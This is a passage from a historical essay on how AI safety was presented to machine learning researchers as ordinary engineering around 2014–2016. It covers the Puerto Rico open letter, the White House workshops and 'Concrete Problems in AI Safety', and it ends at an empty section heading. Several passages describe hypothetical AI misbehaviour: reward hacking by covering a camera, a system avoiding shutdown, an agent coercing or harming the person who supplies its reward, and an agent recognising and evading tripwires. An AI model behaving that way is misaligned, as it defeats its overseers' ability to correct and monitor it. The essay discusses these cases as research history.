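# Presenting AI safety as ordinary machine learning engineering to win researcher support

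## What did machine learning researchers think of AI risk before safety was presented as engineering?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Some of the field's founders feared that a future AI might escape human control and kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. In the mid-2010s, most researchers who built AI systems did not share this fear, and many were tired of hearing about it. From about 2015, some of the people who were worried began describing safety problems to these researchers as technical faults in machine learning systems, the sort any competent engineer would want to fix, and said little about extinction.

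### Machine learning, objectives and a broken vase

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to find a rule in data, so that no programmer has to write it by hand. A White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describes the steps. A practitioner starts with past examples, such as login attempts labelled fraudulent or honest, and sets some aside for testing. The practitioner then chooses a model, a mathematical structure that may have many millions of adjustable parameters, and an objective function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour. Training means adjusting the parameters to get the best score. The practitioner then uses the examples set aside to test whether the rule also works on cases outside the training data.

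The objective function might be the fraction of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the chance that a program wins at the board game Go. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that researchers use for games and robots, the system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward.

A machine can score well without doing what its designer wanted. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who had just moved from Google to the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. A robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The formula takes off no points for a broken vase, so the robot may well walk straight through it. This can happen without any malfunction, because the designer wanted the room left intact but didn't include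 that in the formula.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2014. Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

### The alarm of 2014

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that such a machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a summary by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, describes one of his scenarios. An AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, and then growing portions of the universe, into paperclips.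 GiveWell thought this scenario unlikely but used it to illustrate a general type of failure. As in the vase example, the objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, but this system is able to do much more.

Two famous men brought the worry to a much larger audience. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking, asked about the software that helped him speak, said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

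Researchers complained more about press coverage of AI risk than about the arguments for it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, later recalled that every press article on AI used to carry a picture of the Terminator: "always Terminator, 100 percent" (reprinted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*). Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) responded to coverage of a mild open letter that followed a conference in Puerto Rico that January. It accused reporters of recycling warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher, because experts kept saying there was no cause for alarm.

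In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined AI coverage in thirty years of the New York Times, a total of more than three million articles. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to label each one for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. As a share of AI articles, the fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and the labellers marked loss of control only 231 times. Even that number is probably too high, since one labeller's vote out of three was enough. The Times is one newspaper, and a sober one, so LeCun may have had other outlets in mind. Still, his "100 percent" seems to reflect researchers' annoyance more than what the public was reading.

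### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known expression of researchers' annoyance at talk of AI risk came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, worked on it at Google, and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" and said he worked on neither. He said that people might be dying of pollution on Mars in a few hundred years, and that this would then be a pressing problem, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

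Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he applied it to killer robots at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. The comparison implies both that the danger is very far off and that nobody today could do anything useful about it. The second claim matters more to the argument, because a distant problem can still be worth starting on early if the early work is any good. Ariel Conn, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the long-term dangers of AI, replied by asking, roughly, why people would leave overpopulation for later if they could solve it now.

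In December 2015 the two camps debated on a panel at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the field's main annual meetings. Conn (2015) described the exchange in *The AI Wars*. Ng, who had earlier used Mars as his comparison, now compared concern about AI risk to concern about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. LeCun did not want to discuss human-level intelligence, "because I don't know what that means really", and saw no reason why anyone would build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized" and that such a large change called for preparation. Ng was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. Conn concluded that the panelists agreed on the need to work on safety and disagreed only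 about when to start. Conn's employer had an interest in that conclusion, though Ng's approval of other people's work on ethics does support it.

### The White House workshops of 2016

Safety was a welcome subject when it was described as a practical problem with systems such as self-driving vehicles. In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI, listed in Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), though the government's final report counts five. One of them, in Pittsburgh in June, was about safety and control. Its announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of a self-driving vehicle passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. It also reported that some experts thought the ability to assure safety mattered more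 to the future of AI than better algorithms did.

Conn watched all four workshops and was struck by how often researchers insisted that the speakers keep to "short-term AI issues" rather than superintelligence. Yet when the same people described their own research, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced systems too. This is one observer's impression and isn't based on a count, but written comments from the time support it. The White House had also asked for comments and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the control of smarter-than-human AI, reprinted a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's leading scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence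 as Bostrom had presented it. In the same submission, it asked the government to create and fund "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering".

In the final report, published in October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council similarly judged that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost identical whether or not the worries were justified. It thought people should prepare for speculative dangers by working on the milder ones already visible. If that is right, researchers can do useful safety work without deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

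Andrew Critch of MIRI did not accept this premise. In another of the submissions, he had argued that machine learning moved fast because building something and seeing what happens is often quicker than working out the result beforehand. He thought this approach was fine for present systems but not for the final development of a superintelligent one. On this view, some of the necessary work looks quite unlike fixing faults in present systems.

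### What the objections were

Researchers had several different complaints, and a reply to one of them often does nothing for the others.

The most common objection was that the danger was remote. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and the White House report said at least decades. But researchers disagreed about the timing. In a passage MIRI quotes, the report cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. So a researcher could expect AGI within a working lifetime and still dismiss talk of catastrophe. Researchers were also skeptical before Musk's speech. In 2009, a panel of the same scientific society reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's finding of "overall skepticism".

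Another complaint was that nobody could test anything without a superintelligence to experiment on. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to write the Puerto Rico letter, told Popular Science that the question suited "a few people", and compared it to physicists calculating the effects of some cosmic cataclysm. Yampolskiy's answer is that many papers on AI safety already existed, including a fair number by Yampolskiy. That is a weak answer in an experimental field, where results need to be reproducible. The example of a robot breaking a vase is a better answer, because anyone can put a simulated robot in a simulated room, change the objective function, and count the breakages.

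Some researchers also objected to who was raising the concern. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, complained to the White House about "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". Yampolskiy's list of objections includes the charge that safety researchers do not write code. MIRI answered this kind of objection in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a reply to a sceptical web developer, by naming ten established AI researchers to show that the concern looked respectable. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Legg, Selman, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook. The list shows that interest was not limited to outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence that insiders were afraid. Selman had described an AI takeover as "not that big of a worry for us", and Horvitz, in an essay he co-wrote,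 had judged the risk of losing control to be very small and far off.

The last complaint was that talking about AI risk did damage. The computing society's AI group warned that exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears were both harmful, and that disappointment could bring a backlash against research. Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, wrote that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers who feared for the field's development and funding contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI. He opposes the sceptics and likens them to deniers of climate change, so his catalogue of objections shows which ones were in circulation but not how many people held them. Unlike the other objections, the complaint about damage does not depend on the danger being unreal. Someone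 who thought catastrophe quite likely could still believe that saying so would lose the field its funding or make people less willing to listen to the speaker.

### Choosing examples and keeping silent

Someone who feared an AI catastrophe had two decisions to make when addressing these researchers, and discussions of the period often treat them as one.

The engineering framing means describing AI safety through concrete technical faults of present or near-future systems, in the ordinary language of machine learning. It largely answers the complaint about testing, and partly answers the complaint about outsiders, since the person using it has to know how the systems work. It gives researchers a reason to work on safety even if AGI is far off, though it does not show that AGI is near.

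The second decision was whether to mention superintelligence or extinction at all. Strategic reticence means leaving them out because one expects that mentioning them would reduce support. Plain statement, the opposite policy, means telling researchers openly that one fears catastrophe.

A writer can present AI safety as engineering and still openly discuss the fear of superintelligence escaping human control. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz did both in their 2015 essay *Rise of Concerns About AI*, even though they thought the risk very small. In an example as ordinary as the vase, they ask the reader to imagine telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car setting off at 125 miles an hour among pedestrians. They then write that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence "are variations on this theme", and they call for research on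 those too.

The contrast is sharper between two of the White House submissions that MIRI reprints, because they list some of the same technical problems. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics, including reward hacking (scoring well on the objective by a route that defeats its purpose) and scalable oversight (making a system behave as intended when human feedback is scarce). It introduced them as ways of "addressing long term concerns". X, the research company formerly known as Google X, listed five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Amodei and others had published that summer. These also included reward hacking and scalable oversight, but X recommended them as a route to "better and safer real-world products".

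X's silence is not evidence of strategic reticence, though, because the company may have had no such fear to hold back. The same is true of the scientific society that wanted a discipline of safety engineering and thought superintelligence a distraction. To show that writers deliberately held something back, one has to know what they believed and why they left it out, and a list of technical problems doesn't reveal either.

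## What did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter do to make the subject respectable?

In January 2015, six months after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute brought him and Elon Musk to Puerto Rico to talk with people who built AI systems for a living. The meeting led to an open letter that researchers signed whether or not they feared a superintelligence.

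### Four days in San Juan

In the interview *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recalled complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously and that it "needed to be more mainstream". He then made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things he was not trying to fix, and the conference followed. He dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, but he has probably misremembered, because the guests arrived the next day.

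He gave much the same motive in his 2017 book on AI. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to that book, quotes him as wanting to move the conversation "from worrying to working". He hoped people would stop "bickering about how worried to be" and agree on research projects they could begin at once. This approach applies the engineering framing to running a meeting. People who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone may still agree that somebody should work out how to stop a robot from breaking vases, if they don't have to settle the bigger question first.

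About 80 people came to the conference. The organisers' own account, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), names a scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell. Neither Bostrom nor anyone from MIRI was on the committee. AI researchers were therefore invited by colleagues, which probably helped in a field that resented hearing about AI from celebrities. The organisers let in no journalists and forbade guests to pass on anyone's remarks without permission, so researchers could admit to worries without being quoted in the press.

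The organisers gave three hours to each of four subjects. On Saturday afternoon economists talked about jobs. On Sunday morning AI researchers discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. The organisers held back questions about what such a machine would do until four o'clock, when a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began. The speakers were Bostrom, Musk, Bart Selman, who did not share their alarm, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped to pay for the conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was on the panel. The Monday morning session was about law, including the problem of a carmaker whose self-driving cars save 16,000 lives a year but who faces 16,000 lawsuits.

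The organisers were open with their guests about superintelligence, which they discussed in private for a whole afternoon, but the letter they published about a week later does not mention it.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Most of it describes recent progress in AI and what might come of it, including an end to disease and poverty. The signers then recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They add that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today" and refer to an attached document for examples.

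The open letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, or use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". Its closest approach to a warning is the word "pitfalls", which it does not explain. It contains no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive and no request that anyone slow down. Its only reference to the distant future is a mention of the scientific society's 2008–09 panel on long-term AI, which had doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

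Almost anybody could agree to the open letter's wording. An engineer could take "robust" to mean that a speech recogniser should work in a noisy room, and a lawyer could think of driverless cars. For Bostrom, getting a machine to do what we want is the whole problem. In his paperclip factory example, the machine follows its designers' instructions exactly, but the result is not what they wanted.

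The letter's signers did agree that this research was "timely" and that there was work to do now. The following month, Andrew Ng said that work on preventing evil AI was not productive yet, and his name is not on the institute's list of prominent signers. He could perhaps have signed without contradicting himself, though, because the letter does not mention evil AI.

### Superintelligence in the attachment

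The attached document does discuss superintelligence, near the end. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) later published it under the same title as the letter. They begin with short-term questions, such as how automation will affect wages and whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. They then divide the computer science research into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements doesn't still cause harm. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means letting people intervene once the system is running.

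"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains validity using proofs of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system can fail even when the proof is correct, either because the real world violates φ or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. The paper's example of a bad ψ comes from the textbook Russell wrote with Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and picks the dirt up again. This meets the requirement, but the designer should have required a clean floor.

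The long-term part of the document uses the same four headings.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its requirements | Proving anything about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again | A very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
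| Security | Protecting AI systems from hackers | Building a container for an AI system that might itself do harm |
| Control | Passing control of a car between the software and a human driver | Designing a system that will not try to avoid being shut down |

This arrangement makes the frightening problems look like harder versions of familiar ones. In the entry on shutdown, for example, a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. That reason doesn't depend on a survival instinct, so the document already contained a reply to Yann LeCun's later objection that nobody would build one in.

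Russell and colleagues argue for a modest investment in research without claiming that human-level AI is near. They say only that few people would confidently call the chance negligible, and they recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They compare the investment to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

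By the insurance argument, a precaution that costs C is worth buying if p × L × r is greater than C, where p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss, and r is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents or repays. With home insurance, r is close to 1 because the insurer has signed a contract to pay. Research done decades early comes with no such contract. Russell and colleagues argue about p, but Ng's comparison with Mars was largely a claim that r is about zero for such research, so the comparison with insurance doesn't answer him. The list of research topics answers him better, because some of them, such as proving that software meets its requirements, were already producing results.

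Superintelligence is the last research topic before the conclusion. Russell and colleagues write that other projects have called research on it potentially valuable, and they quote the sceptical panel of 2008–09. They then quote an essay by Horvitz on the possibility that people might "lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences" which "would threaten humanity". The most alarming words in the document are thus Horvitz's, and he immediately goes on to ask whether such outcomes are possible. A busy researcher who read the letter and skimmed the attachment could easily have missed this discussion.

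### Who signed, and what newspapers made of it

The institute's list of prominent signers begins with 35 people who worked in AI or were studying it. Musk is thirty-seventh, Bostrom forty-fifth and Stephen Hawking forty-sixth. Other signers who feared catastrophe included Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. LeCun, Selman, Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, who had played down the danger or soon would, also signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. Both were then dismissive of the danger, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a machine learning researcher who entered the field at about this time.

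Scott Alexander thought sceptics and believers in AI risk were closer than they looked. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he complained that journalists always quoted Ng and LeCun, and he listed researchers who took the danger seriously. In his conclusion, which the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) reprints, he joked that both sides thought a couple of bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that they differed only in which half they said first. That explains how both sides could sign the open letter. But the agreement holds only while a couple of bright people are enough, and someone who thinks extinction is likely will soon want more.

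The number of signatures depends on the date. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, which helped to organise the conference, reported "over 70" on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, an article in the trade magazine CIO, gave more than 1,000. When the scientific society's *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000. A copy of the longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gives over 8,000. The institute's web page shows 11,251 at the top and "over 8,000" further down, and is dated 28 October 2015, nine months after newspapers had reported the letter. The first 70 or so signatories were mostly AI scientists and safety researchers, while the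 later thousands included members of the public, so the early names are more informative than the totals, which do not show how many AI researchers signed.

Reporters reversed the order of the institute's list and put Hawking and Musk first. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending* (2015) carried a picture of the Terminator and described the signers as promising that AI would not end humanity. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* described an attempt to combat the technology's dangers. But Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* explained that nobody was asking for a ban. CIO's headline was calm, but a line beneath it mentioned AI "developing beyond human control".

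Institutions with a signer or organiser of their own were more sober. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) kept to the letter's wording. A post from that week on the website of CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, reassured readers that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries", which left time to start on present problems. The letter's mild wording won signatures, but it did not control what the public heard. A researcher who had signed a statement that AI should do what people want could find it reported in a newspaper as a warning about the end of the world.

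### Asilomar and the taboo

The institute held a similar conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the same main subjects in the same order as in Puerto Rico: economics, human-level AI, superintelligence (again "Science or fiction?"), and law. This time the best-known sceptics came. Ng was on a panel about automation and work, and LeCun gave a talk on human-level AI. Neither appears among the nearly 80 people named in the Puerto Rico group photograph.

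Alexander, who also attended, called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He explained, half-jokingly, that the organisers offered people free food and several days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests could then tell their friends that they had come for the other topics and just happened to be in the building when Musk spoke. The schedule openly listed the superintelligence session, but the other topics gave people an excuse to attend.

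Alexander reports that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of the subject from his professor, then later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

Both of them already thought the subject was worth their time, but they kept quiet because each had guessed wrongly what other people would think. A single public remark by either would have corrected the mistake. Visible agreement by prestigious people makes it easier to speak in the same way. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it and everyone knows that the others know it. A list of famous signers can make it common knowledge that respectable researchers approve of a subject, so people who were already privately interested can admit it even though nobody has heard a new argument.

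The story is weak evidence, because Alexander heard it in a talk and names neither person. But organisers of later letters relied on the same idea. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which was about extinction, was openly meant to "create common knowledge" of experts' concern. In Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark said that after another 2023 letter called for a pause in AI development, politicians suddenly felt "so comfortable asking questions about this".

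The open letter made respectable only what its famous signatories had endorsed. After January 2015, a student could tell a professor that he worked on robust AI and point to Hinton's and LeCun's names. Their signatures did not make it respectable to expect human extinction, because the letter did not mention it.

People can also appear to agree more than they do. Alexander thought Asilomar had done a great job of making it common knowledge that everyone valued this research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He called most of the 23 principles that the guests debated there "generic platitudes". Some guests rolled their eyes at them, while people at other tables nearly came to blows.

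The technical talks at Asilomar had more substance. Researchers discussed a system that treats its reward as uncertain evidence of what people want. Such a system might let a human switch it off because the human probably knows better. The experts Alexander heard thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from scratch. He took this as a reason to start early, before the field had settled on its methods, which answers Ng more directly than the comparison with insurance does.

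### What a signature shows

The institute believed that the Puerto Rico conference had changed minds. In *2015*, the institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end of it "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". This compares the whole field before the conference with 80 invited guests at the end of it. Many of those guests had been worried for years, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Tallinn. Nobody seems to have asked the others their views before and after the conference, which would be needed to show that it changed their minds.

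GiveWell, whose staff attended the conference, was more careful. In August 2015 it wrote that it did not know how far the signers "saw themselves as supporting the idea" that loss of control was a problem worth research, but it argued that the answer made little difference. If signers did support the idea, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they did not, they had signed without looking closely, which meant that the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and that was also a reason for concern. This argument deserves suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion whatever the signers believed. GiveWell overlooked signers who had thought about superintelligence, rejected it, and wanted more robust software anyway.

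LeCun is probably an example. He signed in January, and at the conference panel in December he declined to discuss human-level intelligence. Horvitz signed too, and in April he went on American public radio with Russell and Tegmark, where all three stressed how much they agreed. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, took this as a sign that the public had moved on from asking whether the concerns were legitimate. Yet in the passage Galef quotes, Horvitz says the concerns need attention and that he remains "largely optimistic" about the outcome, both views he already held before the conference.

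The conference was one of several possible causes of the change during 2015. Conn lists others from that year, including the growing readership of Bostrom's book, a second open letter (on autonomous weapons), and a grant of 15 million dollars for a new research centre. At the end of the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk announced 10 million dollars for research grants, which gave academics a financial reason to take an interest, unrelated to anyone's reputation.

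*Diary of a Doomer* recalls that by 2016 other researchers had mostly stopped mocking AI safety. The memoir credits this to the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and to a first workshop at a major conference, and does not mention Puerto Rico. When strangers at conferences asked what the writer worked on, the writer would say it was stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would answer that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Asked whether they were worried themselves, they said not really. The writer felt like a member of a cult whom everyone was too polite to contradict. This is one person's recollection from about ten years later, but it fits what LeCun and Horvitz said in public: researchers had become willing to hear about AI safety, but most were no more afraid than before.

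## Why did the authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, and *Diary of a Doomer* credits it with helping to end the mockery. All six of its authors worked in machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, a Google research group, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Some of them had been arguing about superintelligence for years, but the paper hardly mentions it.

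### Accidents, large and small

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from a wrong objective function, careless training or another mistake in building the system. They wrote that public discussion had mostly concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligence with a badly written objective, and cited Bostrom's book. They thought "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had made the same complaint and had both published responses to Bostrom.

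Setting superintelligence aside doesn't imply that Bostrom was wrong about it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone can still agree that engineers can study how to keep a robot from breaking vases without discussing superintelligence.

Superintelligence appears again near the end of the paper, in a survey of related work. There Amodei and colleagues listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They expected their practical approach to help with many risks, "both short- and long-term". In the conclusion they called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and wrote that the risk of larger ones was "more difficult to gauge" but worth preparing for. They did not say there how large an accident they meant.

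In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to "ground concerns in real machine learning research". He called the paper's five problems long-term research questions, "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He did not mention any future catastrophe.

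Christiano and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, addressed possible recruits more directly. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), they acknowledged that many people in the field were unsure how much safety work was possible yet, and hoped the paper would inspire more of them to try. That doubt was also the stronger half of Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars, the claim that nobody could yet do anything useful. A list of experiments answers that claim without settling when AGI will arrive.

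### A robot that cleans offices

Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Two of the problems, negative side effects (such as the broken vase) and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective function. For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can hack its reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something it can't see through.

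Scalable oversight matters because people cannot check everything the robot does. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it would be useless if it asked about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers.

The last two arise during learning, even if the objective is right. Safe exploration means the robot can try new ways of mopping but never puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from training. A robot that learned its job on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap.

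The treatment of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows what the paper meant by "concrete". A designer can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so the paper suggested a general penalty for changing things. The simplest penalty grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's current state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. But this distance includes changes that other people make. The robot scores better if it prevents those too, so it will resist anyone who rearranges the furniture. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That can also fail, because standing still is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer also has to choose how to measure distance, since a spinning fan is constantly changing by some measures and never changes by others.

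"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a first experiment in which a simulated agent has to move a block across a room with many vases in the way. Researchers change the layout every time and see whether the agent learns to avoid obstacles that nobody told it about. Bart Selman had thought superintelligence was a question for "a few people", but any student with a simulator could work on this problem.

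"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still describes some frightening possibilities in its technical passages. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". They also suggested tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that trigger an alarm when an agent exploits them, but warned that a capable enough agent might recognise and avoid them. In 2015, Stuart Russell and colleagues had also put superintelligence at the end of a list of familiar problems, but they had at least discussed it as a separate topic.

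### What they had already heard from MIRI

There is good evidence of what two of the authors believed, because they had argued about superintelligence on the record.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about why they thought MIRI's strategy was bad, and brought them together with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Yudkowsky held that an AI had to be designed for safety from the beginning, and that nobody could add safety to an arbitrary powerful system afterwards. Steinhardt was not convinced, and thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Amodei asked whether a statistical vision system of a sort he thought Google might build within 10 or 20 years would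 really make a larger AI dangerous.

When Steinhardt also pressed him on testing, Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee only for what it covers. If someone tests a system 10,000 times in simulation and then runs it once in the real world, the real run does not come from the same distribution as the tests, and the difference would be enormous for a superintelligence.

This is distributional shift in a hypothetical machine, described nearly three years before the robot that washes pets. Amodei came to the same problem through speech recognition, where he had helped to build a real system. He later told an interviewer that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for Americans and terrible for someone with an Indian accent.

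Steinhardt also considered what other researchers would find relevant. In MIRI's *Conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2014), he said that more people could see how program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) bears on AI safety. The relevance of decision theory, the study of rational choice and one of MIRI's main interests, was "not at all obvious to most researchers".

Steinhardt set out his own position in a 2015 essay for other researchers, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He asked whether AI deserves as much care as engineers give to other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it deserves more.

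He answered the first question with a firm yes, under the heading "Ordinary Engineering". Machine learning models were hard to understand, hard to divide into parts, and fragile. A program that picked out names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on one collection of documents and only 58 per cent on another that looked much the same. He thought hardly any machine learning researcher would dispute these weaknesses, yet few were working on them.

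Under "Extraordinary Engineering" he gave a tentative yes to the second question. He set out to name harms on a global scale, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, and a highly capable AI that gains great power while pursuing too narrow a goal. He also gave reasons why such a system would be harder to control than a bridge. One was that a machine can correct its factual errors when its predictions fail, but may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. He doubted that humanity would keep direct influence over its future once machines outdid people at essentially everything, unless people took specific measures to ensure it. He did not expect this soon, and he insisted that he was not being alarmist.

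Amodei and colleagues named Steinhardt's essay, along with Christiano's writings, as an inspiration for parts of their paper. They drew heavily on its ordinary half. The extraordinary half appears mainly in a remark, citing Steinhardt, that accidents happen throughout engineering but that preventing them may matter especially in AI. The group therefore already had a version of its argument, written for the same readers, that discussed global catastrophe openly, but it published one that did not.

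### Amodei's explanations

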